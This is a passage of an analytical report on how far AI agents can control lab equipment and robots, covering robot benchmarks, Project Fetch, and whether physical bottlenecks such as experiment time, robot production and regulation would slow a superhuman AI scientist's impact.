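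Much of the preparation happens before the agent starts. *A Programmable Optics Cloud Laboratory* (Vaidya, Silva and colleagues, 2026) describes a laboratory at MIT where a robotic arm arranges mirrors and lenses for experiments with light. The team put the components in 3D-printed housings that the gripper can hold, and used printed markers so that cameras can find them. A catalogue lists the actions each component supports and, where relevant, the range allowed for each action. Without the housings and markers, the robot would have to recognise a bare lens and pick it up without touching the glass.

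Agents have therefore reached the second degree of physical action, operating connected equipment, but not the third, controlling robots in unprepared places. The instrument drawer is the closest case because nobody had designed it for a robot, but the system had a model of it to practise on and an arm already installed within reach. No agent in this work comes close to directing industry.

Preparation is taking less time, though. At Carnegie Mellon it took eight hours instead of several weeks, and a student at the University of Washington connected six instruments in under a week, including the time to write the drivers. At QuEra, setting up the laser took weeks for the first wavelength and one night for the second. If this continues, the equipment argument will become stronger, because agents will be able to use many more of the machines that laboratories already own.

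Bai and colleagues say their next step is to measure whether their system needs less engineering and human help with new tasks as it gains experience. So far, the successful runs are much better documented than the help people gave the system.

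## Does skill at reasoning carry over to robots?

Most laboratory machines stay in one place and handle plates and vials of standard sizes. Kitchens and hospital wards are much less controlled. If training AI on mathematics and science also made it better at controlling robots in such places, general physical ability might be closer than the laboratory results suggest. The training argument depends on this kind of transfer from reasoning to physical control.

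### Moravec's paradox

Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), published five days after the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, described a test in which leading language models controlled a simulated humanoid. No attempt ended with any laundry in the washing machine.

Tasks that people find hard, such as chess, can be easy for machines, while things a toddler does without thinking can be very hard for them. Roboticists call this pattern Moravec's paradox, after Hans Moravec, who described it in the 1980s. Ma's *Transforming the Future of AI and Robotics with Multimodal LLMs* gives a common version of the idea, that reasoning takes little computing power while sensing and moving take a lot. That version fits less well now that reasoning models use so much computing power in data centres.

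Moravec's own explanation was evolutionary. Animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, so people do both without noticing the work, while abstract reasoning is recent and feels like an effort. This explains why people misjudge which tasks are difficult, but not why a machine that learns from data rather than evolving should find seeing and moving harder than reasoning.

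Scarce data better explains today's models. The internet holds trillions of words, but almost nobody writes down how their fingers move when they fold a shirt. Robot developers have to record such movements themselves, usually by having a person steer the robot. OpenAI had about 100 people doing this work in three shifts, according to 凤凰网科技's *刚开出330万元年薪抢人，OpenAI突然撤销机器人团队，行业要变天了！* (2026). Even if each person recorded for a full eight hours, they would produce only 800 hours of recordings a day.

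Controlling movement also requires speed. Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026), in *Claude plays robotics*, estimate that controlling the joints of a legged robot in real time takes about 83 commands a second. Language models at the time could send one every 2.5 to 5 seconds, 200 to 400 times too slow. When GPT-6 Astra had to control a walking four-legged robot directly at 50 commands a second, it lasted five seconds, according to 机器之心's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026).

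Faster chips would not solve every problem. Berman and colleagues paused their simulations of legged robots while each model worked out its next command, so a slow model was at no disadvantage. Still, no model got the humanoid to stand up from the floor even once.

### Language models in control of a robot

Artificial Analysis tested AI models on a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. Each model got five practice attempts at each of ten household and light industrial tasks, and could keep only the notes and code it wrote during practice. The firm then scored it on ten new scenes per task, each with a different room, lighting and layout.

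GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 scored attempts, Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41. Astra succeeded every time at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding a number on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart brought by a conveyor. Every model also walked the robot to its goal every time without moving a package. These four tasks account for 40 of Astra's 61 successes, so it succeeded in only 21 of 60 attempts at the other six. Together, the models got five dishes into a dishwasher rack in 90 attempts.

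The results don't clearly separate skill at reasoning from skill at movement. In the chess task, the robot has to give checkmate in one move. Finding the move should be trivial for these models, but Astra didn't get a perfect score, presumably because the robot also has to grip a small piece and set it down on the right square. Yet fitting the part onto the cart also takes precise movement, and Astra succeeded at that every time.

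Simulated objects can behave differently from real ones, so tests on real robots matter more. The robotics company XDOF gives models 16 tasks on a two-armed robot and runs each task 30 times. GPT-6 Astra succeeded 19.6% of the time and GPT-6.2 Astra, two months later, 41.2%, according to 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026). Each figure comes from 480 trials, so chance can't explain the difference. The newer model also tied a knot in a rope and unfolded a T-shirt. Earlier models had failed to unfold the T-shirt in all 143 valid attempts.

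Precise contact remains difficult. In tests that 机器之心 describes, GPT-6 Astra put a red block into a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts, but fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot in only two of 20. The block can land anywhere in the bowl, while the puzzle piece jams against the edge of the slot if it is slightly out of place.

Speed and cost are also far from practical. *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), by Playground, a company that ranks robot-control systems, reports that the best language model completed one in ten of the hardest tasks on a leading test with real robots. Each completed task took about 30 minutes and $115 of computing. Playground calculates that if the pace since September continued for a year, the best model would complete nine in ten of these tasks, at three minutes and $12 each. This projection is based on less than three months of results, and just two new models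 accounted for much of the gain in that time.

### Project Fetch

Anthropic's better-known tests with a robot dog measure something different. In August 2025, the company randomly divided eight of its researchers, none of them robotics experts, into two teams of four. Both teams spent a day trying to make a robot dog fetch a beach ball, one with Claude's help and one without (*Project Fetch*, 2025).

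Both teams began with the manufacturer's hand-held controller. Then they had to connect their own computers to the robot dog's camera and to its lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light, and write a program to steer it. Finally, they had to make the dog find and fetch the ball by itself, which neither team managed. The team with Claude completed seven of the eight tasks and the other team completed six.

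Claude helped most with connecting to the hardware. The team without it believed a false claim it found online, gave up on the easiest method and needed a hint from the organisers. But that team was faster at some other steps, including writing its steering program. Each condition had only one team, so differences between the eight people could explain part of the result.

In the second phase of *Project Fetch*, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) gave the programming tasks to Claude Opus 4.7 alone. A researcher plugged in the laptop, typed the first instruction and approved commands.

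| | Time on the four tasks both teams completed | Lines of code written |
|---|---|---|
| Team without Claude | 361 minutes | 1,136 |
| Team with Claude | 181 minutes | 10,309 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 alone | 9 minutes 35 seconds | 1,045 |

Opus 4.7 was almost 19 times faster than the team with Claude. But the team had never done this work, and a specialist might have needed far less than three hours. The tasks were also mostly programming. Claude read the robot dog's sensors and sent commands such as "walk forward", while the manufacturer's software moved the legs.

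Claude also failed the one task that required fine control of the ball. It got the dog behind the ball and facing the right way, but its pushes were too clumsy to bring the ball back. People using the hand-held controller could do this after some practice, because they saw the ball drift and corrected the next push. A researcher with more robotics experience managed to program the dog to fetch.

Project Fetch is therefore good evidence that language models can quickly learn to use an unfamiliar robot through its software. This supports the equipment argument but provides little evidence about dexterity.

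### Models trained on movement

Robot companies usually start from recorded movement. A person steers the robot through a task, often hundreds of times, and the developers train a model to produce similar movements from the camera images. Google researchers built an influential early example, RT-2, by taking a language model that could process images and training it further on 130,000 robot demonstrations (Williams, 2026, *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*). RT-2 takes an image and an instruction, and outputs the position and rotation of the robot's gripper. Researchers call this a vision-language-action model, though "movement model" is a simpler name.

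Gemini Robotics 2.5, which Google DeepMind announced in November 2026, produced one of the best results in a real workplace. In a proof of concept on Mercedes-Benz production lines, a humanoid running Google's models picked and packed car parts with 96% success. That is much higher than any language model's average in the tests above, but the robot did one kind of job in a known place. If the 96% applies to each part and the robot handles one part a minute, someone would have to deal with a failure about every 25 minutes.

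Physical Intelligence, whose π series of models runs from π0 in 2024 to the more recent π0.7, aims at a wider range of household tasks. The roboticist Benjie Holson designed a set of challenges that were supposed to be too hard for the robots of the time, and the company's robots completed most of them within months. Holson told Scientific American in *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* that inserting a key and spreading peanut butter had seemed to require a sense of force. The company's robots have no force sensors, but they learned both tasks from camera images and more demonstrations.

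Demonstrations work well mainly for the tasks they cover, which is why language models have done surprisingly well against these specialised systems. *OpenAI撤销机器人团队* (宋, 2026) reports that in an Nvidia test with simulated robot arms, GPT-6 Astra working through a coding agent succeeded 74.8% of the time, compared with 51% for the specialised models. Language models also now hold the top two places in Playground's ranking, which combines many tests.

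But the advantage depends on the task. 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* reports that in another simulated test, four language models beat the specialised ones at following instructions and understanding space. All four did worse than a specialised model called Paimon on complex actions such as opening doors and pouring. Russ Tedrake of MIT, cited in O’Shei's (2026) *OpenAI bets general models can replace robot brains*, says that companies working on factory floors collect site-specific data that general datasets can't reproduce.

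### How the two kinds of model share the work

A robot can use more than one model. In 2022, a Google system called SayCan used a language model to break a request into steps. If someone asked the robot to clean up a spill, the language model could plan for it to fetch a rag and go to the spill. Separate software then carried out each step. The language model could be slow because it had to make only a few decisions.

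The same division, in which a faster part keeps the robot steady while a slower one plans, can happen at several levels. With GPT-6 Astra, the language model often chooses where the gripper should go next, and a standard geometric calculation finds the joint angles that put it there. For humanoids, *Simulation and Human Mocap* describes HOVER, an Nvidia controller that turns instructions, such as positions for the head and hands, into rapid motor signals. HOVER learned in simulation and worked on a real robot without further training.

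Berman and colleagues tested how much this helps. When language models directly controlled a simulated arm in a kitchen, the best completed 5.5% of tasks. The researchers then added a movement model, MolmoAct, which proposed each movement for the language model to accept, change or replace. Success rose sharply for every language model but stayed well below what MolmoAct achieved alone. Claude Mythos Preview, the strongest model overall, did worse here than two older Claude models because it overrode good proposals too often.

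The result changed on three new tasks that the team devised. MolmoAct alone never completed any of them, while Mythos Preview, supervising it, completed a significant share. A language model is probably most useful to a robot as a supervisor when something happens that the demonstrations didn't cover. Such events also make it difficult for robots to work in places that haven't been prepared for them.

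The arrangement has practical weaknesses. Large language models run in data centres, so a robot that depends on one may lose its ability to reason when its internet connection fails. Zeyu Shen, a Princeton researcher whom Williams interviewed, also considers Astra too slow to react to sudden changes. *Robot-Use Agents*, an essay on an MIT site, however, treats robots as one more kind of tool that an agent can call, and predicts that developers will overcome the delays and unreliability.

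### Why language models improved

Three things could explain the recent gains. Training on subjects like mathematics and physics may improve general abilities, such as planning and spatial reasoning, that the model then applies to robots. Models may have become better at coding and using tools, which would help because robots are partly controlled by software. Or developers may have trained their models on robot data. A physics score is useful evidence of future robot skill mainly if general ability is the cause.

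Coding matters. Most of Project Fetch was programming, and Opus 4.7 excelled at it. Across 21 language models, Playground found a rank correlation of 0.81 between coding scores and robot ratings (1 would mean identical rankings). But newer models tend to be better at nearly everything, so general ability could also explain the correlation.

Nvidia's test comes closer to separating them. Without the coding agent, GPT-6 Astra generated the robot's actions directly and still succeeded 66.3% of the time. The coding agent added 8.5 percentage points, but the model would have beaten the specialised systems without it, so being able to write code can't fully explain the result.

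The newest models give another reason to doubt it. Playground used language models released before October 2026 to estimate the robot rating to expect from a given coding score. GPT-6.2 Astra is 382 points above that estimate and Claude Fable 5.2 is 190 above. On Playground's scale, a 400-point lead means 10 to 1 odds of outscoring a rival on the same test. Against a model with the same coding score and the expected robot rating, GPT-6.2 Astra should win at odds of about 9 to 1, and Fable 5.2 at about 3 to 1.

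General ability, at least as standard tests measure it, doesn't seem to explain the two gaps either. When Playground also adjusted for a broad index of intelligence, they barely shrank, to 362 and 186 points. Google's models show the reverse pattern, with coding rising from the 64th percentile to the 84th between Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon while the robot rating rose by only 70 points. Between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, coding rose by seven percentile points and the robot rating by 317 points.

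Playground believes that the leading companies have begun training their models specifically for robots, though it admits that public results can't confirm this. OpenAI's data laboratory certainly gave it the means to do this. Shao (2026), in *OpenAI disbands its robotics team*, reported in November that the company had since moved its robotics researchers onto other teams, and 凤凰网科技 says they joined its core research department. This will make it even harder for outsiders to tell the effects of robot training from general progress.

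There is evidence that robot training is not the only cause. Ilie and colleagues wrote in June 2026 that Claude's gains did not come from a concerted effort on robotics. Unitree's founder, Wang Xingxing, said in October that the company had not trained the GPT model that controlled its painting robot (徐, 2026, *Astra冲击波与具身行业的50天*). His statement does not rule out robot training by OpenAI.

Better spatial skill could also explain the jump. Williams notes that OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Astra with three-dimensional designs the system had made, including a house and a car transmission. Training a model to use design software may unintentionally improve its control of a gripper. That would be transfer to robots from office work rather than from scientific reasoning.

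Berman and colleagues tested reasoning more directly by varying how much a model could think before it acted. More thinking made little difference to most results, and sometimes made them worse. The clearest exception for Claude was Mythos Preview on navigation tasks, where the score ranged from 40 to 54 out of 100 depending on how much thinking was allowed. Mythos Preview improved much more when it could place a cursor on the camera image and look up what was there and how far away it was, which raised its success rate with the robot arm from 6% to 32%.

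These results suggest that the models knew what to do but had trouble locating things. They don't rule out that skill at reasoning carries over to robots, because thinking for longer is different from learning to reason better in training. The study also came before the autumn models, which might make better use of extra thinking time.

The fair test of the training argument, which compares equal amounts of different training, could be adapted to robots. One copy of a model would train on science problems, another on programming, a third on recorded robot movement, and a fourth on ordinary text for comparison. If the science copy then controlled robots better than the ordinary-text copy, scientific reasoning would have transferred. Comparing the science and programming copies would show whether science training helped more than programming did. None of the studies above includes such a test.

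On present evidence, coding probably explains much of the progress up to the summer of 2026, and something more specific to space and movement explains most of the jump since September. No evidence yet points to science in particular as a cause. The distinction may not matter to someone who only wants to know when robots will become useful, because the same companies are building all these abilities into the same models. But a developer could leave out the robot or spatial training and still get a superb score in physics, so a physics score alone is a poor guide to how well a robot will perform.

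### Do language models understand the physical world?

Critics have long objected that language models lack grounding, meaning a connection between words and the things they refer to. A model may have read a thousand descriptions of a heavy pot but never lifted one. *Evaluation of Habitat Robotics using Large Language Models* (2025) says that models that were already strong at mathematics and coding "lack an embodied understanding of the physical world". Rodney Brooks, a pioneer of robotics at MIT, goes further. *Can bolting LLMs onto robots improve the robots' performance?* quotes him as saying, "Language is not related to the hard problems of robotics in any way."

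Some recent failures look as the objection predicts. In the RoboColiseum test, a language model recognised a pot but gripped it awkwardly. Berman and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a real robot dog and drew a mark at the centre of its camera image. Claude noticed a rubbish bin, judged that it was safely to the left of the mark and walked the dog into it. The dog's leg caught on the bin and dragged it a couple of metres. Another model, Grok 4.1 Fast, saw its target reflected in a glass door and sent the dog charging at the door. No model could guide the dog around one loop of the office corridors.

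After the pot failure, the testers added a hint about how to hold the pot, such as telling the model to grasp the handles, and the robot lifted it properly with both hands. The model could turn words about handles into a correct movement, so it had failed earlier because it didn't use the relevant fact without being told, not because it had no understanding of handles. That is still a serious weakness in a robot working alone.

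Today's models learn from images as well as text. Berman and colleagues replaced the camera images with detailed written descriptions to see what the images contributed. Older Claude models did better with the descriptions, which suggests they could not get precise positions from a picture. Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 did slightly worse with them, so they got something from the images that the descriptions left out.

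Brooks's claim is too strong given the results of late 2026. A language model now ties knots with real robot arms, and language models lead a ranking that includes systems built for robots. The narrower objection that models learn little from language about contact, force and a robot's own position holds up better. It fits the jammed puzzle piece and the lost robot dog. It also suggests giving models aids such as the cursor and a compass reading, which helped every model that Berman and colleagues tested with them and require no new theory of meaning.

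Feedback helps for the same reason. The system in the RoboColiseum report normally gave the language model a measure of how far each movement differed from the one it had requested. In one comparison without this feedback, success at following instructions fell from 90% to 80%, and the average attempt took 58 minutes instead of 33.

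## How much would physical bottlenecks slow a superhuman scientist?

Bai and colleagues used a robot to make quantum dots that had to stay at 60 °C for eight hours, and a more intelligent agent would have had to wait just as long. The invention argument depends heavily on how often a superhuman scientist would face such waits. If they are short or avoidable, new robots and factories could soon follow the ideas for them, but if they are long, an AI could be far ahead of every human scientist for years while the physical world changed little.

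### A formula for one project

Suppose a share f of a project's time goes on physical steps, such as growing cells or running a furnace, and the rest goes on thinking. If the thinking becomes s times faster and the physical steps take as long as before, the whole project runs

1 / (f + (1 − f)/s)

times faster. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, and use it to work out how much a program gains when only part of it can run on many processors at once.

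If a project takes ten months, four of them for physical work, an AI that thinks 100 times faster than the people it replaces would cut the six months of thinking to about two days. The project would still take four months and two days, which is only about 2.5 times faster. Infinitely fast thinking would save only another two days.

The AI might also shorten the physical work by choosing experiments better so that it needs fewer, replacing some with simulations, and running others in parallel. If this cut the four months to one, the project would run about 9.4 times faster.

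| Physical share of the project | Speed-up when thinking is 100 times faster | Speed-up when physical time also falls fourfold |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50 | 81 |
| 10% | 9.2 | 29 |
| 40% | 2.5 | 9.4 |
| 80% | 1.2 | 5.0 |

Hardly anyone in this debate objects to a large s. People who expect rapid change dispute the assumption that physical time stays fixed, and many think it could fall much more than fourfold. People who expect delay doubt that it can fall so far. Some also think f is larger than it looks, because it should include time spent waiting for computers, deliveries and permits.

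The formula describes a single project. A million AIs could run many projects at once if they had the equipment, so total progress could speed up more than any one project does.

### The case for rapid change

The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra has one of the boldest expectations. In a passage quoted in Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), Cotra predicts that a large population of superhuman AI agents would probably develop "truly sci-fi technologies like near-light-speed spacecraft or molecular nanotechnology" within a year or two. (Bostrom's molecular manufacturing is the same idea.)

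Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, suggests measuring such claims against the average pace of progress over the past 20 years in fields like batteries, materials and robotics. The measure is how many years of progress at that pace these fields would make in each calendar year once AI did all their intellectual work. Cotra suspects that many people who worry little about AI expect it to match human minds soon but to transform the physical world slowly.

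If human engineers would need 200 years to develop molecular nanotechnology (an invented figure), an AI that did it in two would be making 100 years of progress a year. Thinking 100 times faster can't achieve that alone if the project involves any physical steps. If physical steps took up 40% of the human engineers' time, an AI that thought 1,000 times faster would still have to complete those steps about 43 times faster.

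Forethought, a research organisation, makes a more cautious and much more detailed case in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). It argues that a "technology explosion", a century of technological progress in a decade, is more likely than not. This would start soon after AI matches human researchers, or possibly a few years later because of fixed lags.

The argument depends on how fast research effort would grow. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year. When Forethought made its estimate, better models and more computing power to run them were increasing the cognitive work AI can do about 25-fold a year. Even if that slowed to fivefold a year, AI research effort would grow about ten-million-fold in a decade.

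More effort brings diminishing returns, which Forethought models with a standard equation from growth economics:

growth rate of technology = α × S^λ × A^(−β)

Here S is research effort, A is the level of technology and α is a constant. Forethought sets λ at 0.75, so doubling the number of researchers makes progress only about 1.7 times faster, partly because they duplicate each other's work. It sets β at 2.4, so once technology has doubled, the same effort produces growth at about a fifth of the earlier rate. With these values, achieving a century of progress in a decade would take roughly a 600-fold increase in research effort. A ten-million-fold increase would produce more than 300 years of progress.

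This calculation assumes that research requires only thinking, which Forethought acknowledges is untrue. A second version assigns 30% of the input to physical labour and equipment, because labour accounts for about 70% of research spending. If the physical input doesn't grow, a tenfold speed-up takes about 80 times as much thinking instead of 22 times. This correction is small compared with ten million. Forethought allows for a somewhat larger correction and still finds far more AI effort than would be needed to fit a century of progress into a decade.

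### Can thinking replace experiments?

The correction is small because Forethought chose a Cobb–Douglas function, in which extra thinking can always make up for missing equipment. With equipment fixed, 1,000 times as much thinking makes research 38 times faster, a million times as much makes it about 1,400 times faster, and there is no upper limit. In the project formula, a physical share of 30% means that the project can never run more than 3.3 times faster. The results differ mainly because Forethought's function assumes that thinking can replace experiments indefinitely, while the project formula assumes it can't. It matters less that one model uses shares of spending and the other shares of time.

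The 70% figure also overstates thinking's share of the research input, since research salaries include those of people who work with their hands. If thinking supplied only half of the input, 1,000 times as much thinking would make research 13 times faster.

A footnote in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* uses a less favourable equation, based on a point from the economist Phil Trammell. AI researchers first do all the tasks that can be done in parallel, and progress then depends more and more on experiments that must be done in sequence. Under this equation, ten million times as much effort raises technological growth from 1.5% to 19.6% a year, or about 13-fold. That is still more than tenfold, but the calculation doesn't account for ideas getting harder to find as technology advances. With so little margin, the case "no longer seems clear", according to the footnote.

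Forethought's estimate depends heavily on the choice of equation. Economists have fitted these equations to a world in which research effort grew by about 4% a year, so the fits can't show which equation would hold if effort grew fivefold every year.

Forethought also argues, without relying on an equation, that slow fields don't set the average pace, so mathematics, computer science and computational biology could supply a century of progress even if medicine and particle physics stood still. This reasonably supports a claim about average progress, but it is much weaker support for a claim about power over the physical world. The mathematics results of autumn 2026, for example, have barely changed the physical world. A new chip factory can't open until its slowest part is ready.

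Forethought's better argument is that AI scientists with plenty of thinking time but few experiments would design each experiment very carefully, reanalyse old data, and use simulations where they could. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, for example, has predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins. Forethought estimates that laboratory methods would have taken 80 years to produce what AlphaFold did in one year.

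But AlphaFold learned from protein structures that experimenters had spent decades measuring, and experiments can still reveal details important for drug design that it doesn't predict. Prediction replaced experiments there because the field already had many good measurements. A superhuman scientist working on an unfamiliar class of materials would first have to collect such measurements.

### How long one experiment takes

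Quinn (2026) argues in *sensor-actuator bandwidth is an undertheorized crux about takeoff dynamics* that people who debate the speed of AI progress pay too little attention to how much harder some sciences are than others. Sensors bring an agent information about the world, actuators let it change the world, and bandwidth is how much of either can get through in a given time. An agent writing software gets detailed error messages within milliseconds, but if it needs a protein, it might have to hire someone online to order one from a synthesis laboratory and then wait for it.

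*Interface bound agents #3*, a blog post, uses sound to illustrate how the rate of incoming data limits an AI. An AI that receives one sample of a sound wave per second may be able to follow very slow Morse code, but it can't follow speech. At 8,000 samples per second, it gets telephone-quality sound. More intelligence can't recover speech from the slower signal because the AI never received the necessary information.

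A test with a yes-or-no result supplies at most one bit of information, enough to halve a list of equally likely possibilities. Suppose exactly one of 4,000 candidate materials works. Testing them one by one takes about 2,000 tests on average. If the laboratory could test mixtures, and a mixture tested positive whenever it contained the right material, 12 tests would be enough. A clever scientist could therefore save a lot of laboratory time, but couldn't reliably get below 12 tests without already knowing something about which candidates were likelier. Powders that react with each other can't be tested as a mixture, so the laboratory might still have to test them one by one.

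The differences between fields are enormous, as a few of the tests described so far show.

| Test | Time for one result | Results in a year, one after another |
|---|---|---|
| Building a piece of software | Milliseconds | Hundreds of millions or more |
| Relocking QuEra's laser | Up to about 14 seconds | About 2 million |
| Heating and reading a plate of quantum dots | 8 hours | About 1,100 |
| Sequencing RNA to see which genes are active | 3 days | About 120 |
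| A drug trial that measures survival after five years | At least 5 years | None |

In materials science, the A-Lab averaged one target compound every seven hours, though an average over many samples can be shorter than the time each one takes.

The RNA figure comes from Plasmidsaurus' *3' RNA-Seq for Everyday Sequencing*, an advertisement for a sequencing service that charges $50 a sample for academic users and $80 for companies. A thousand samples would cost $50,000 to $80,000, which a well-funded AI project could easily afford. The results would still take three days, plus the time to grow and treat the cells. Equipment can cost much more than the tests, as QuEra's laser bench did.

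Money can buy more experiments in parallel, but it does much less to shorten a sequence in which each experiment depends on the last. The quantum-dot plate tested 48 combinations in its eight hours, but someone had to choose all 48 before seeing any results. This works well if the right answer is probably on the list, but not if the first result shows that the list was wrong.

Quinn notes that the most extreme scenarios of fast AI progress assumed an AI that would get nanotechnology right at the first attempt. That would reduce the rounds of experiments to one, the fewest possible. If a project used to take 50 rounds, its physical time would fall 50-fold, which is roughly what the nanotechnology example required. Cotra's timetable may therefore depend on AI getting very difficult things right almost immediately, unless new equipment makes each round much shorter.

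Nobody knows how far prediction could replace physical experiments. A superhuman scientist would by definition predict results much better than the models in SciPredict did, but some results may be impossible to predict from existing knowledge. The human experts in that study judged this to be true of some of the experiments they were given.

### Noise, patients and rules

Results can be unclear as well as slow. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik et al., 2026) contrasts mathematics with biomedicine, where each test is "slow, costly, and partially informative".

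Suppose half of the patients with some illness recover without treatment, and a new drug raises this to 60%. A standard trial needs nearly 800 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A superhuman scientist who designed the drug in an afternoon would need just as many for the same trial, because some patients recover and others don't for reasons that have nothing to do with the drug. The scientist might find a blood test that shows the effect earlier and more clearly, but would first have to show that the test predicts recovery.

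In a 2024 essay, Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed thinking about the "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much benefit extra intelligence brings when other things are in short supply. Economists ask the same question about labour or land. A farm with one field gains little from its hundredth worker. Amodei lists factors that can limit what intelligence can achieve, including the speed of the outside world, missing data, systems too complex to predict, human rules and the laws of physics.

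Amodei expects these limits to matter most at first, and AI to find ways around many of them later. For biology, he guesses that 50 to 100 years of progress could happen in five to ten years. That is about the same tenfold acceleration as Forethought's estimate, but Amodei bases his on what slows biologists down rather than on a growth equation. The agreement is mildly reassuring, but both are informed guesses. Amodei also assumes a fairly modest superintelligence. Much more capable AI might remove some of the limits on the list by inventing new ways to measure cells or building laboratories that run far more experiments.

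Human rules are, in principle, the easiest limit to change. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives the example of the Pfizer–BioNTech COVID-19 vaccine. A key meeting on its US emergency authorisation took place almost a month after the final trial results came out, possibly in part because the regulator must announce such meetings at least 15 days in advance. A government could drop that requirement overnight. It could also let patients take a drug before a five-year trial ended, but it would be less certain that the drug worked.

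### Scarce computers

Physical bottlenecks may slow even AI research, although an AI that improves AI can test its ideas inside a computer. InternetUA's *Суперінтелект впирається у фізичний світ* (2026) summarises a podcast interview in which Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former head of research, argues that AI research is short of experiments rather than scientists. When McGrew ran research at OpenAI in 2024, the limits were the number of graphics processors, where they were and how they were connected.

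McGrew was responding to a popular argument for runaway progress, according to which AI research goes twice as fast if AI does half of the work, ten times as fast if it does 90%, and 100 times as fast if it does 99%. This is the project formula with infinitely fast thinking, where f is the share of researchers' work that AI can't yet do. McGrew objected that f leaves out the experiments, which still need processors after every researcher's job has been automated.

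McGrew estimates that AI researchers use their processors at about 35% of the best possible efficiency for making discoveries. Full automation might raise this to 90%, a 2.6-fold gain that McGrew compares to the step from GPT-4o to reasoning models such as o3. Going from 90% to 99% would add only another 10%. Progress would jump once, then slow again until someone built more data centres.

This argument depends on the best possible efficiency not improving. Forethought reports that the computing power needed to train a model to a given level was falling about threefold every year because researchers found better methods. If AI researchers find such methods faster, the best possible efficiency will rise, and the single jump could become a series. McGrew could reply that people found those methods while their supply of processors was growing quickly, so the trend doesn't show what would happen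 if the supply stopped growing. Epoch AI has studied this question and considers it "quite plausible" that automated AI research would improve AI very quickly, and it doesn't see clear evidence that the bottlenecks are strong enough to prevent this.

McGrew's argument is stronger outside AI research, where experiments need biological laboratories and test sites as well as processors. McGrew says that even an AI that could design a structure to capture all the energy of a star would need bulldozers to build the factory that makes the bulldozers. McGrew now runs Arda, which sells factory automation, and so benefits if people believe manufacturing is the hard part. But McGrew thinks the problem is temporary and expects that factories will eventually design and build other factories.

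### From designs to factories

The industrial explosion that Forethought expects also centres on self-building factories. At present, adding machines to an economy without adding people brings diminishing returns, because someone has to operate and repair the machines. If AI and robots could do nearly all of that work, they could mine materials, make parts, assemble robots and build more factories and power plants. Each round of building would expand the industrial base for the next, and AI would make each round more efficient.

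Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?* divides the transformation into three phases. In the first, AI directs human workers. In the second, machines can reproduce themselves, and in the third, manufacturing reaches atomic precision. A critic cited in the comments on the LessWrong post *The industrial explosion* thinks Forethought may have underestimated what AI could achieve by directing people, because the best workers may be many times better than the average one.

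*Contra EY*, an older LessWrong essay, treats the same dependence on people as a serious obstacle, because an AI that relies on fallible people to carry out its research can't go much faster than they do. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* argues that this limit would be temporary, because an AI able to do every remote job could also operate robots. That may be true of remote control in general, but the jammed puzzle pieces and failed laundry tasks of 2026 suggest that fine physical control could arrive some time after skill at office work.

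Forethought gives several estimates of how fast industry could grow. New power plants and high-tech factories take about one to three years to build, though Tesla built its Shanghai factory in ten months. If automated factories could copy themselves in two years, and three quarters of them were doing so at any given time, their number would double about every two and a half years.

A faster estimate is based on what robots could earn. A $100,000 robot that worked almost around the clock might do the work of five people on $50,000 a year each. After $25,000 a year in running costs, it would pay for itself in less than six months. But this assumes the robot is as good as the workers at everything they do, and that the work stays as valuable when there are many more robots. Even if the robot earns enough to buy a second one, factories may not have the capacity to build it.

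Epoch AI's *how fast could robot production scale up* reports that robot production doubles about every three years on average and can't grow much faster until new factories open. Most parts are easy to get. The main exception is high-precision reducers, the gear systems that turn a motor's fast spin into slow, exact movement. Their supply limits production to about 500,000 humanoid robots a year, which is 30 times the current output of roughly 17,000.

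Forethought considers what would happen to the price of robots if production rose from 17,000 to a billion a year, which is about 16 doublings.

| Time for production to double | Time to reach a billion humanoid robots a year |
|---|---|
| Three years, the current average for robots | 48 years |
| Two and a half years, Forethought's self-copying factories | 40 years |
| Six months, robots that pay for themselves | 8 years |
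| One week | 4 months |

The forecast therefore depends almost entirely on the doubling time. Forethought bases its case for doubling times of days or weeks on biology. Fruit flies, which have brains, digestion and limbs, can double their total mass in less than a week under ideal conditions. A commenter on *The industrial explosion* argues that engineers might do better, just as they have built machines faster than a cheetah, because evolution didn't select for the fastest possible doubling time.

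The comparison between fruit flies and robots leaves out most of the supply chain. A fruit fly in ideal conditions lives on food that other organisms made, while a robot needs refined metals, motors and computer chips. Epoch AI calls the comparison weak evidence, useful mainly because it shows that physical things can double very quickly.

Better designs might remove some bottlenecks. Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots* describes three projects to reduce the number of gearboxes a robot needs. One of them replaces the gears with magnets. Other groups are developing artificial muscles. If one of these designs worked, the shortage of precision reducers would matter much less. A superhuman engineer might well find such a design sooner, but someone would still have to test how it wears and build a supply chain for the new part.

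### Working out one technology at a time

Much of this debate is about averages, such as overall growth in technology. Epoch AI argues that researchers have thought hard about how capable AI might become but have hardly examined how difficult particular technologies would be to build. It proposes precisely defining one technology, specifying how many AI workers are available, how fast they think and what equipment they have, and then estimating how long they would take to build it.

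Epoch AI knows of only one public example. Damon Binder designed a minimal solar power system for an economy with plenty of robot labour, and found that it could double in size in a matter of weeks. This is much better evidence than the fruit flies, because engineers can check each step of the design. But Binder assumes the robots already exist, so the estimate doesn't include the years it might take to make them.

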